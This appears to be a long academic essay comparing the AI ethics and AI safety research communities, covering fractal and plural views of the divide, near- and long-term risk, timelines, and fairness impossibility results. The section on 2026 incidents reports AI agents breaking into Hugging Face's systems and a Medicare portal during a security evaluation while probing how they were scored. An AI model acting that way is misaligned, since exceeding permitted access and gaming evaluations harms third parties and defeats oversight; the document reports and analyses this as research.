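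They also make a concession that weakens the plural view. They think the communities do differ over how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this one disagreement contributes to others about urgency, funding, regulation and the good faith of opponents. If so, many opinions should correlate for good reasons, without any pressure to conform. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent has a reason to want strict licensing that someone who puts it near zero does not have. Opinions on the pay of workers who label training data are a better test of whether people are sorting by community, because they do not depend on whether AI will escape control. If these opinions also divide by community, the cause may be loyalty or a difference in moral values. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in Alignment, which seeks to protect as many people as possible, including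 future generations, whereas Ethics gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

### One disagreement that repeats

The fractal view needs only a few oppositions. One is between technical research, which studies the model alone, and sociotechnical research, which studies the model together with the people and institutions around it.

Suppose a safety researcher studies how hospital staff react when a model gives dangerous advice. A colleague who analyses the model's internal calculations would call her work sociotechnical, while an AI ethics researcher who studies why hospitals buy such systems and what happens to nurses' jobs would call it technical. Both descriptions would be correct. On the plural view, her position would be mixed, whereas on the fractal view it is an ordinary position within one wing of AI safety.

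A researcher may not always hold the same position. Abbott writes that researchers face these choices "day in, day out" and that hardly anyone makes them the same way in every context. One person can write a technical paper and later a sociotechnical one, so it is easier to sort a community's work into wings than its members.

The inner wings, the part of each community that leans towards the other, can be hard to tell apart. *Scale-Free Identity* (Lietz 2016), a thesis on how social network research developed, applies Abbott's idea to the sociology of science and concludes that the realists on the constructionist side and the constructionists on the realist side "may be hard to distinguish or may collaborate". Lietz finds a similar pair in network research. Mark Granovetter reported in 1973 that people were more likely to hear about jobs through weak ties, such as acquaintances, than through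 strong ones. Almost twenty years later, Ronald Burt argued that people can profit by deliberately building such ties. In Lietz's reading, the two arguments describe the same structure but belong on different branches, because Granovetter stressed how networks constrain people and Burt stressed how people use them. A map with two wings on each side is also incomplete, because some scholars fit on no branch.

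The plural and fractal views also differ over what happens to people who take a middle position. For Bristow and colleagues, surprising validators can weaken the division. Adloff and Büttner describe a less successful attempt by the German sociologist Hartmut Esser, who extended rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by the choices individuals make, to cover norms and interpretation. He and a colleague presented the result as an integration of sociology's three main paradigms. A rational choice theorist replied that it was just a broad version of rational choice theory, while interpretive sociologists felt that it did not go far enough and still counted Esser in the rational choice camp. If AI research works the same way, both communities will still see a safety researcher who takes up fairness as a safety researcher, however far her work has moved.

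### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a scale runs from 0 for purely technical research to 10 for purely sociotechnical research. AI safety has a technical wing at 1 and a sociotechnical wing at 4.5, and AI ethics has a technical wing at 5.5 and a sociotechnical wing at 9. If all four wings are the same size, AI safety averages 2.75 and AI ethics averages 7.25, a gap of 4.5. The two wings within each community are 3.5 apart, which is almost as much. Sociotechnical safety and technical ethics are only 1 apart.

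AI ethics and AI safety are distinct communities when compared by their averages, but the sociotechnical safety researchers at 4.5 are closer to some AI ethics researchers than to anyone else in AI safety. The fractal view therefore implies that the inner wings of the two fields should collaborate with each other.

The wings stay in order with these numbers, but inner wings can also cross, as Abbott's survey researchers and ethnographers did. Here they would cross if technical ethics moved down to 3 and sociotechnical safety moved up to 6, while the outer wings stayed where they are.

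| Distance between | Wings in order | Wings crossed |
|---|---|---|
| The two community averages | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The two wings of AI safety | 3.5 | 5 |
| The two wings of AI ethics | 3.5 | 6 |
| Sociotechnical safety and technical ethics | 1 | 3 |
| Technical safety and technical ethics | 4.5 | 2 |
| Sociotechnical safety and sociotechnical ethics | 4.5 | 3 |

If the wings are in order, sociotechnical safety researchers and technical ethics researchers are the most likely to work together across the divide. If the wings are crossed, the most likely partners are the technical researchers in both communities, who might share a method for testing models. Sociotechnical safety researchers are then as close to the sociotechnical wing of AI ethics as to the technical one. Either pattern would support the fractal view, so researchers who looked only for the first could miss the second and wrongly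 reject the theory.

Even a small distance does not guarantee collaboration. Abbott observes that the order in which a researcher makes two moves affects where she ends up. A safety researcher who starts from loss of control and then turns to institutions may study how a laboratory's staff supervise its models. An AI ethics researcher who starts from discrimination and then turns to the model may study its error rates for different groups. The two could get the same score on the scale but have little to write about together. Lietz analysed 25,760 articles on social networks published between 1916 and 2012 and found that subdomains can take up each other's ideas while a gap in co-authorship remains.

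### What each account predicts

If the rival-programmes account is right, the gaps inside each community should be small. Suppose AI safety's wings were at 2.5 and 3, and AI ethics's at 7 and 7.5. The averages would be 2.75 and 7.25, as in the first version of the example, but the wings of each community would be only half a point apart and the inner wings 4 points apart. Deciding between the rival-programmes account and the fractal one therefore requires measuring the gaps inside each community, because the distance between the two averages can be the same under both.

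Testing the plural view requires at least one more scale. One candidate runs from engineering researchers, who try to repair and build systems, to critical researchers, who ask whether anyone should build them. If the plural view is right, a researcher's place on the technical scale should be only weakly related to her place on this one, with many technical researchers doubting that a system should exist and many sociotechnical researchers wanting to improve it. If instead nearly all technical researchers are builders and nearly all sociotechnical researchers are critics, the two scales amount to one, and the plural view is wrong about them.

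The fractal and plural views can both be true, since an opposition can recur inside each community and still be unrelated to the other oppositions. But they conflict over what the disputes inside a community are about. If the plural view is right, safety researchers may disagree mostly about matters that have nothing to do with AI ethics, such as how soon powerful systems will arrive, whereas the fractal view implies that they also disagree about the matters that divide them from AI ethics.

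Some of the evidence comes from co-authorship records, which Roytburg and Miller analyze using three measures. Homophily is the share of links that join two members of the same community. Bridge concentration is the share of the shortest paths between the communities that run through a small set of well-connected authors. Separation is the average number of steps from a safety author to an ethics author, minus the mean of the averages within the two communities. If two safety authors are on average 4 steps apart, two ethics authors 6, and a mixed pair 8, the separation is 8 − 5 = 3.

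Suppose homophily is 80 percent, so that 20 percent of links cross the divide. On the fractal view, these links should come mostly from whichever pair of wings is close. On the plural view, they should be spread across both communities, because almost anyone may share some opinion with someone on the other side. If the rivalry account is right, there should be few such links, and 20 percent would be hard to explain. A high bridge concentration would show that a few authors make most of the links between the communities, but we would still have to read their papers to learn which wing they belong to.

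### When an inner split counts

The main danger of the fractal view is that a flexible reader can find any opposition anywhere. Of any two papers on AI safety, one will say more about users, and the reader can call that one sociotechnical. She can then split the more technical paper's neighbours in the same way, and go on until every group consists of one person. Abbott encourages this when he tells researchers who are short of ideas that they can make a positivist or an interpretive move in any method, at any point and at any level. That is useful advice for someone looking for a new project, but a theory whose pattern can be found everywhere explains nothing about AI research in particular. According to Adloff and Büttner, Abbott admits that the theory began as an intuition, partly an analogy with self-similar objects in physics, and that it has to be borne out by evidence like any other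 theory.

The plural view has a similar weakness. With enough questions, every researcher has a unique set of opinions, and the two communities disappear simply because there are so many questions. The predictions therefore concern how strongly opinions correlate rather than how many combinations exist.

From here on, an inner split counts only if members of the same community argue over it, and only if their dispute is about the same opposition that separates the two communities. An AI ethics researcher's complaint that AI safety is too technical is evidence of the divide at level one, while the same complaint made by a safety researcher to other safety researchers is evidence of a split at level two. Critch made this complaint in a June 2024 LessWrong post, "Safety isn't safety without a social model", which Bristow and colleagues cite as criticism of a too narrowly technical approach.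 A single post is weak evidence of a split, though, until someone defends the position it criticizes.

The rule will miss some real divisions, especially between groups that have stopped reading each other. It can also give too much weight to a few people who enjoy arguing in public. But missing some divisions is acceptable, because it makes the fractal view harder to confirm, and support for that view is otherwise too easy to find.

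## Near-term and long-term risk

People often describe AI ethics as dealing with near-term harms and AI safety with long-term ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the divide is "often a proxy" for this tension, and their comparison of the two literatures partly supports that. AI ethics researchers have long studied injustice and other observable harms, while AI safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Words for racial disparity and facial recognition occur almost only in AI ethics papers, and references to catastrophic risk almost only in AI safety papers. But the vocabulary peculiar to AI safety also includes technical bugs and backdoor attacks, which affect systems already in use, so the divide is not only about time.

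### Four differences behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, an AIES paper, argue that the two labels each bundle together answers to four questions:

- capabilities: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
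- extremity: does the research cover harms of every size or give priority to the very largest?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and writers often switch from one question to another. In a 2017 career guide to AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today". He defined long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is far more advanced. Neither definition covers harm that today's systems will cause in forty years.

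The table gives a rough placing of four topics that Prunkl and Whittlestone mention.

| Topic | Systems involved | When the harm occurs | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions by software | Current | Now | Well documented | Grave for those affected, limited in scale |
| Lasting inequality caused by such decisions | Current | Over decades | Uncertain | Possibly very large |
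| Autonomous weapons | Current or slightly better | Now or soon | Partly understood | Possibly very large |
| A superintelligence that escapes control | Far more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Extinction |

Biased decisions and an escaping superintelligence fit the usual picture, because the first is near-term and the second long-term by almost every measure. Autonomous weapons and entrenched inequality are harder to classify. Lists of near-term issues usually include autonomous weapons, although a war fought with them could kill a great many people. Inequality can become entrenched over time without any technical advance, but a researcher who studies this has to speculate about the future as much as many safety researchers do.

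Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research groups on a chart of capabilities against impacts. They put AI Now, a New York institute that studies the social effects of AI, under current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, worked on the long-term effects of both current and advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work between the two, on the medium- and long-term effects of current and near-future systems. They thought this area was the most neglected. A researcher who has to choose between "near" and "long" is likely to overlook it.

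Confusing the four questions also makes people talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, similarly complained that nobody could work productively on a problem so far from anything they knew, and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

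Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between certainty and extremity may be the main cause of the divide between the communities. The largest imaginable harms are mostly the least understood, so a researcher who wants solid evidence and one who wants to prevent the worst outcome will choose different projects even if they agree on AI timelines. Moral views matter too. Someone who believes that the worst-off should be helped first has a reason to study fairness no matter how soon superintelligence arrives.

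Their argument rests on published definitions and examples, and they did not count how many researchers hold each combination of views. They also concede that the four dimensions are related. Most researchers may therefore have views near one of the two corners, and "near-term" and "long-term" may be poor names for a real division. A better test is whether people in the same community argue with each other about these questions.

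### Safety researchers who disagree about catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to defining AI safety by catastrophe. They don't dismiss the danger, and Kirk-Giannini has also written on the case that advanced AI could be catastrophic. On their "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked. In practice, though, much of the field works with what they call the "Catastrophic Conception". For example, the stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is the possibility that misaligned AI is the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

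They first argue that concern about catastrophe is not what unites safety research. Most of this research consists of experiments on existing models, and a technique for resisting malicious inputs has no special link to extinction. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text in its training data, so a researcher who assigns these outputs to different fields misses their common cause.

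Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the Catastrophic Conception affects whose work is considered. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on a current model, and only one adds that the result should also hold for more dangerous systems later. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research. Those who add such a paragraph will mostly be people who already saw catastrophe as the main concern, so the definition excludes others with the same findings.

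Some safety researchers worry that a broader definition of AI safety would take effort away from preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on preventing catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did, though they suspect it would not.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. It compares a community that ranks every project by its expected reduction in harm with one that does the same under a restriction, and the unrestricted community is bound to do at least as well. But no real funder has such a ranking, because people disagree about the expected harm itself, for the same reasons that separate AI ethics from AI safety. A field with a narrow purpose may also protect work that a general competition would neglect. The proposal also partly resembles Abbott's absorption. It would bring research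 on bias and privacy under the name of AI safety but leave out questions about the legitimacy of power and about justice for people already harmed, because these are not primarily about reducing harm.

Before Critch complained that safety research was too narrowly technical, he and David Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which kept extinction separate and called the work of preventing it "existential safety". They chose extinction over catastrophe in general because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They did not argue that extinction was likely or that preventing it should override other concerns.

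Critch and Krueger claim that the systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival, but that solutions to their safety problems might still help later if they carried over to more capable systems. They also claim that present problems people don't usually call safety problems, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of survival once AI is powerful enough, just as a badly governed institution can endanger the public. Their list of social conditions that could lead to disaster includes the economic displacement of people and a decline in human abilities as machines take over more tasks.

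Critch and Krueger connect AI ethics to extinction directly, without first making it a branch of safety. They are also warier than Harding and Kirk-Giannini about continuity between present and future systems. They warn that a technique that works on today's models but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security, so which techniques will generalise is a research question in its own right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that whether a technique generalises varies from case to case. Their dispute with the Catastrophic Conception is therefore more about the extremity of an event, and how much a present experiment can reveal about it, than about when it will happen.

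### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled a collection of 383 papers for their review of AI safety, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and later extended it. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic literature, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added another 117. From these, they kept papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation and whose results applied beyond one narrow use.

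They then sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example in classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data. The next largest deals with a lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains proofs about imaginary agents that tamper with their own rewards, along with some papers that discuss extinction directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft and power stations reliable. They think that equating AI safety with preventing extinction shuts out researchers who came to the field by other routes, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures too.

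The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and a researcher who makes a classifier tolerate mislabelled photographs may never have visited the Alignment Forum. Like their later corpus, the review leaves out such forums, and it also omits most preprints. It is good evidence of a large literature on the safety of present systems, but weaker evidence about the community that calls itself AI safety.

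Surveys of AI researchers at large have a similar limit. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them about AI, and Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". But most people who build AI are not safety researchers. The median respondent in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite gave extinction a 5 percent probability, and someone can give that estimate while worrying more about something else.

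In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article for people who work on policy, Kasirzadeh draws on the review to recommend keeping unlikely catastrophes "on the radar" while giving most prominence to risks that researchers can already measure and reduce. Safety researchers who accept Bostrom's reasoning would reject that order of priority, because it gives more weight to how certain a risk is than to how extreme it is.

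### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also tries to remove the choice between near-term and long-term risk. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

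Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and many of the problems in it are established subjects in AI ethics.

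In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his worries about extinction were different from Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, he was wrong to separate them this way, because the harms Gebru studies may be early stages of what he fears. The later argument about gradual disempowerment, that people could lose their influence over society piece by piece, also does not require a sudden takeover.

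Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how Covid-19 began as a regional outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic supports only part of the hypothesis, namely that a crisis can spread quickly. An existential catastrophe must also be irreversible, and the world's economies largely recovered from Covid-19. She gives no probability for either route and calls for simulations to test the accumulative one.

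The two routes call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh proposes central controls on advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She also wants many bodies to watch different sectors for accumulating risks and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A government could do both, but it would have to divide its money and staff between them.

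### Short and long timelines

Another long-running dispute within AI safety really is about dates. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey in which AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10 percent chance that they would within nine. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biological brains to estimate when computers would have enough power to train a transformative system. Her median estimate was about 2050. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method the following year, and in 2022 Cotra revised her median to about 2040.

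The answer affects what people work on. A researcher who expects such systems within a few years needs methods she can test on current models, while one who expects them in forty years has time to work on theory or train students. The first researcher may be trying to prevent extinction, and a belief that it could come soon is likely to make her less patient with research on hiring software. She may therefore have no more in common with AI ethics than the second researcher does, even though her concerns could be called near-term. The dispute over timelines divides AI safety along a different line from the one that separates it from AI ethics, which is what the plural view predicts.

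The argument over catastrophe comes closer to a fractal distinction, since safety researchers criticise one another for neglecting present harms much as AI ethics researchers criticise them. Abbott's theory also requires the near-term wing of AI safety to resemble AI ethics, but the evidence for this is weak. Safety research on present systems can be as far from AI ethics as research on superintelligence is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 20 percent of papers that ignore the other community deal with robustness and malicious inputs, but none of the 59 papers that seriously combine the two communities' concerns deal with these topics. Both communities study what happens when a system encounters data that differ from its training data, but safety researchers ask whether its performance falls, while AI ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair.

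### Documented and anticipated harms in AI ethics

Within AI ethics, too, some work studies what has happened and some anticipates what might. Researchers studying an existing product can check whether its problems have been fixed, which they cannot do for a system that does not exist. "Actionable Auditing", a 2019 AIES paper by Raji and Buolamwini, returned to the three companies whose face classifiers "Gender Shades" had tested and found that all of them had released new versions with smaller gaps between groups. But audits usually happen after a product has been used on people.

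Other AI ethics researchers try to anticipate harms before they occur. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, presented "Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" at FAccT in 2022. The paper lists 21 risks and separates those already observed from those only anticipated. At AIES the same year, Julia Barnett and Nicholas Diakopoulos presented a study that asked members of the public to foresee the effects of decision-making software used by governments. Neither project was about extinction, so the harms anticipated in AI ethics are usually less certain than those already observed, but not much more extreme.

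"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023), a FAccT paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, went further towards AI safety. Chan and his co-authors argued that researchers on fairness and accountability should prepare for systems that pursue goals, plan ahead and act on the world with little human involvement. They anticipated that their own audience might object that calling software an agent excuses the company behind it. They answered that the word describes how little control people have over such systems and does not reduce human responsibility.

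The subjects do overlap, but it isn't clear that the overlap comes from a group within AI ethics. Krueger, who co-wrote "ARCHES", also co-wrote this paper, as did other researchers better known for work on AI safety. Some of the long-term research at FAccT may likewise come from people outside AI ethics. People in AI ethics also argue less openly about time horizons than people in AI safety do, and they have only a faint version of AI safety's dispute over catastrophe. The closest they come to a challenge is Prunkl and Whittlestone's complaint to an AIES audience that the field neglects the distant effects of current systems, and that complaint was aimed at both sides of the debate.

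### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reached computer systems belonging to people who had no part in testing them. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a security evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. In September the public learned that an agent had reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June.

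These incidents made loss of control a near-term risk on most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. The systems existed, the effects were immediate, and at Hugging Face both the victim and the developer confirmed what had happened. Such cases now differ from the older subjects of AI ethics only in extremity. Here the usual comparison is reversed, and the loss-of-control cases are the less extreme ones, since neither incident came near a catastrophe.

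In METR's account, the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them, which resembles the reward hacking that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described ten years earlier. The incidents also weaken the use of Raji and colleagues' objection about functionality to dismiss loss of control, because these agents got into another company's systems.

Yet the questions that AI ethics researchers usually ask apply just as well. Hugging Face and the people who depend on Medicare had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Australians waited about three months to hear about it. Chan and colleagues' point about responsibility applies here because a report that describes the agents' goals can draw attention away from the managers who decided how to test them.

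Agents have already acted outside their developers' control, so the argument about timing has shifted to when, if ever, such an event would be too large to reverse. A safety researcher can see the Hugging Face attack as a small, early case of that danger, while a critic can see it as a familiar kind of corporate negligence that existing law can remedy. In the October 2026 version of their comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still list the conflict between present and long-term harms as unresolved. They ask for a framework that would treat algorithmic bias and future loss of control as degrees of the same thing, a loss of human agency to those who hold more power.

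Their corpus ends in July 2025, a year before the attack, so it cannot show how either community responded. It shows that the two had done little to prepare together for such a case. Of the 163 papers that do not ignore the other community, about a third discuss catastrophe and how to frame it, but only six deal with the dangers of many AI systems acting at once. Safety researchers had warned that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe. Chan and colleagues had pointed out in "Visibility into AI Agents" (FAccT 2024) that agents built from the same components may share weaknesses.

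## Technical and sociotechnical research

To find out what went wrong at Hugging Face in July 2026, a technical researcher would examine the agents alone, while a sociotechnical researcher would also examine the test's designers and the network on which they ran it.

AI ethics includes technical research, and the best-known result of that research is algebraic. Many people nevertheless assume that technical work belongs to AI safety and the rest to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention hostile critics who dismiss AI ethics as a concern with "non-technical" problems.

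### The fairness impossibility result

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of highly rated defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

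Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that meets Northpointe's standard cannot also make errors at equal rates in both groups, as ProPublica's standard requires. She related four quantities, each measured within one group:

- the base rate (p), the share of the group that reoffends
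- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low-risk
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program rated high-risk.

One equation ties them together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting people. The program correctly rates a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as high-risk. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it rates high-risk by mistake. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the fraction of those people who are mistakenly rated high-risk.

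Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffends, compared with 30 percent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
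| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = about 13% |

In both groups, 70 percent of the people the program rates high-risk reoffend, and it rates 30 percent of those who reoffend as low-risk. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. If people rated high-risk spend a year in jail and people rated low-risk spend none, those who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.6 months in group A and 1.5 months in group B.

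A county can remove this gap only by giving up something else. If it keeps the PPV at 0.7 and brings group A's false positive rate down to group B's, the program will miss 70 percent of group A's reoffenders instead of 30 percent. It could instead set a different cutoff for each group, so that both error rates are 30 percent in both groups. A high-risk rating would then be right 70 percent of the time in group A but only 50 percent of the time in group B. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPV differ may be the best choice in some cases.

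The real gap in base rates was smaller. In ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants' odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times those of white defendants. When Chouldechova allowed for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, their odds were still 1.72 times as high.

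*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a rating. It considers three conditions. Scores should match the reoffending rate within each group, so that about 60 percent of the people who score 0.6 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risk in her head faces the same conflict.

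Both proofs take the base rates as given, which is what marks research as technical here. But Chouldechova also called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and warned that her data recorded whom the police had caught, while the outcome of interest was who had committed another crime. According to the FBI figures she cites, the police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the same share of each group reoffends, say 60 percent, but the police catch five in six of the reoffenders in group A and only half of those in group B, the records will show base rates of 50 and 30 percent, as in the example.

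### The abstraction traps

Sociotechnical researchers in AI ethics begin with questions like how the police produced those base rates. Computer scientists are trained to abstract, which means leaving out whatever a problem does not need. In "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", a 2019 paper at the conference now called FAccT, Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that people working on fair machine learning had left out the social setting that makes a decision fair or unfair. They described five traps that follow from this, all of which apply to the two groups of defendants.

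The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. COMPAS produces a score, but a judge decides whether to detain the defendant. Suppose the county chooses separate cutoffs for two groups so that the program meets a fairness test, wrongly flagging 30 percent of the non-reoffenders in each. If judges then detain 90 percent of the flagged people in group A but only 60 percent of those in group B, they wrongly detain 27 percent of group A's non-reoffenders and 18 percent of group B's, so the court's decisions fail the same test.

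A program can also go wrong when people move it to a new setting, which Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. In a town where only 10 percent of defendants reoffend, a program with the same 30 percent error rates would flag 70 reoffenders and 270 others in every 1,000 people, so a high-risk rating would be right about 21 percent of the time. Moving a program to a different use changes even more. Chouldechova mentions a score that American federal probation officers use to decide who needs support. A person mistakenly rated high there gets unneeded help, not a longer sentence.

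The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea. Defendants may care whether they can see their score, challenge it and hear reasons for the decision, none of which appears in the equation. The impossibility result supports the critics on this point. It proves that the standards conflict but doesn't determine which a county should give up, so someone with the authority to choose has to decide.

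Adding a program to a court also changes how people there behave, and overlooking this is the ripple effect trap. A judge who used to explain each release may start deferring to the score, because nobody will blame her for detaining a defendant with a high score. The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. If people reoffend because they leave jail with nowhere to live, the county may prevent more crime by paying for housing than by adjusting any cutoff. This raises the question of whether to build such programs at all, which engineering and critical researchers dispute more directly.

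Selbst and colleagues recommended that designers attend to process rather than solutions, and draw the boundary of a problem widely enough to include the people in it. Two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had earlier helped to develop a method for finding and removing unequal effects from data, which is the type of technical fairness research the paper criticised. The criticism therefore came partly from within that field, which is very strong evidence of a level-two split.

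Technical researchers can answer some of this criticism. Chouldechova ended her paper by noting that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professionals' own judgement, and that the right response to a biased tool was to fix it. A court that abandons COMPAS goes back to relying on judges whose error rates nobody measures. Technical researchers have also included people's reactions in their models. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) treats the people under assessment as responding to the decision rule, for example by choosing how much to invest in qualifications. Such models don't address the formalism trap, and they only partly answer the ripple effect objection, because they contain only the reactions that researchers thought to include, and a judge's nervousness is harder to model than an applicant's rational choices.

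Slides for a University of Edinburgh course have since summarised the traps for students, and UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* has turned them into questions for developers, such as what unintended changes in behaviour their software might cause.

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) extend the criticism to computer science education in *Abstracted Away*, an AIES paper. The three graduate students recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experience. They describe a data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records, in which they had to delete patients whose data looked anomalous. The assignment included a discussion question about how this might harm the people removed, but they still had to use the cleaned data because a program marked their answers.

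Raman and colleagues accept grounded abstraction, where researchers decide what to leave out in light of the purpose and setting. They object to ungrounded abstraction, where researchers discard details that matter to either. Most technical fairness researchers could accept this distinction, and Chouldechova's warning about arrest data is an example of it. But three people's account of their training cannot show how common the problem is, and they criticize computer science departments more than technical research on fairness.

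### Alignment as a property of the model

Technical safety researchers treat alignment much as Chouldechova treats positive predictive value (PPV), as something they can measure in a system before anyone asks who will use it. For example, whether the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shuts off its camera to avoid seeing dirt doesn't depend on who owns the office.

Technical researchers have good reasons to focus on the model itself. A capable system with the wrong objective could do harm in anyone's hands, and might get around the institutions meant to restrain it. Developers can change how they train a model, but they can't reform the courts or the labour market. They can also repeat tests on a model before release, while they can still cancel it.

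Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office for part of 2022, objected to this boundary in "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial in *Science* in July 2023. Companies were paying for safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products, and governments were starting to fund the same research. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. As the title suggests, they were also asking who gets to define safety. Neither came from the AI safety community, so the editorial is better evidence of a division between AI ethics and AI safety than of one within AI safety.

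In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the objection into a procedure, drawing on safety engineering. Engineers in older industries checked each part of a plant for ways it could fail and added up the results. This works badly for complex systems, where the way parts and people interact can cause an accident even when every part works. The paper therefore recommends examining an AI system at three layers, each taking in more of its context.

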